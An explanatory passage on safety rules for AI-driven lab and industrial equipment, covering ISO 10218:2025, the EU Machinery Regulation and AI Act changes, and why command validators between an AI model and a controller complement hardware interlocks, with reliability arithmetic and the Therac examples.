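The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for safety functions that apply whatever program moves the robot. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the contact limits formerly in ISO/TS 15066. The standard now refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because whether people can safely share a space with an arm depends on the tool, the load and the layout as well as the arm.

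Standards are usually voluntary, but machinery law is binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Some older guides give January 14, the date before a correction listed by the consultancy IBF Solutions. Under Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with some autonomy must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. This requirement resembles a bounded command interface with position limits. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a language model that doesn't change after training.

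The rules for AI in machinery are still incomplete. A regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved most of them from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The aim, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), was to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III. These should apply by August 2, 2028, but how strict they will be is not yet known. The July regulation also clarified the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which covers any component whose failure endangers people or property. A model that moves a heavy arm could therefore count as one even if it has no safety task.

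Many laboratories will fall partly outside these rules. The Machinery Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. This exemption would cover much home-built apparatus, but it does not cover a commercial robot arm on the same bench.

### The case for finer limits

A laboratory with good interlocks still needs validators, because an interlock has to permit everything the equipment is for. For example, an incubator might keep human cells at 37 °C and sterilise itself at 90 °C between experiments, so its thermal cut-off has to be above 90 °C. The cells die at around 45 °C, so a command to heat them to 60 °C would kill them without triggering the cut-off. Only a check that takes account of the incubator's contents can apply a limit of 38 °C when cells are inside.

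Tightening the interlock would stop the incubator from cleaning itself, and people tend to bypass safeguards that interrupt their normal work. Operators at Institute, West Virginia, did this before the vessel exploded. A validator's limit is easier to adjust to each experiment, which also makes it easier to get wrong.

Relying on interlocks alone would also reduce their safety margin. An interlock with a PFD of 0.01 is adequate if a dangerous situation arises once a year, because it will then fail about once a century. If a model's commands cause 50 such situations a year, the same interlock will fail about once every two years. Its rating also assumes that demands are rare, which would no longer be true. A validator that stopped 90% of those commands would extend the interval between failures to 20 years, even if it were not nearly reliable enough to protect people by itself.

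Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends checks between the AI and the controller that would do this job. As Help Net Security summarises them, they reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap the rate of change, flag values outside the normal operating range and require a person to approve safety-related changes. The flag is the most useful addition to an interlock, because it covers values that the equipment can survive but doesn't normally use. Someone also has to investigate each time an interlock trips on a model's command, even if nothing broke. A software fault had been blowing the Therac-20's fuses, but nobody identified it until the same fault had killed patients on the newer Therac-25.
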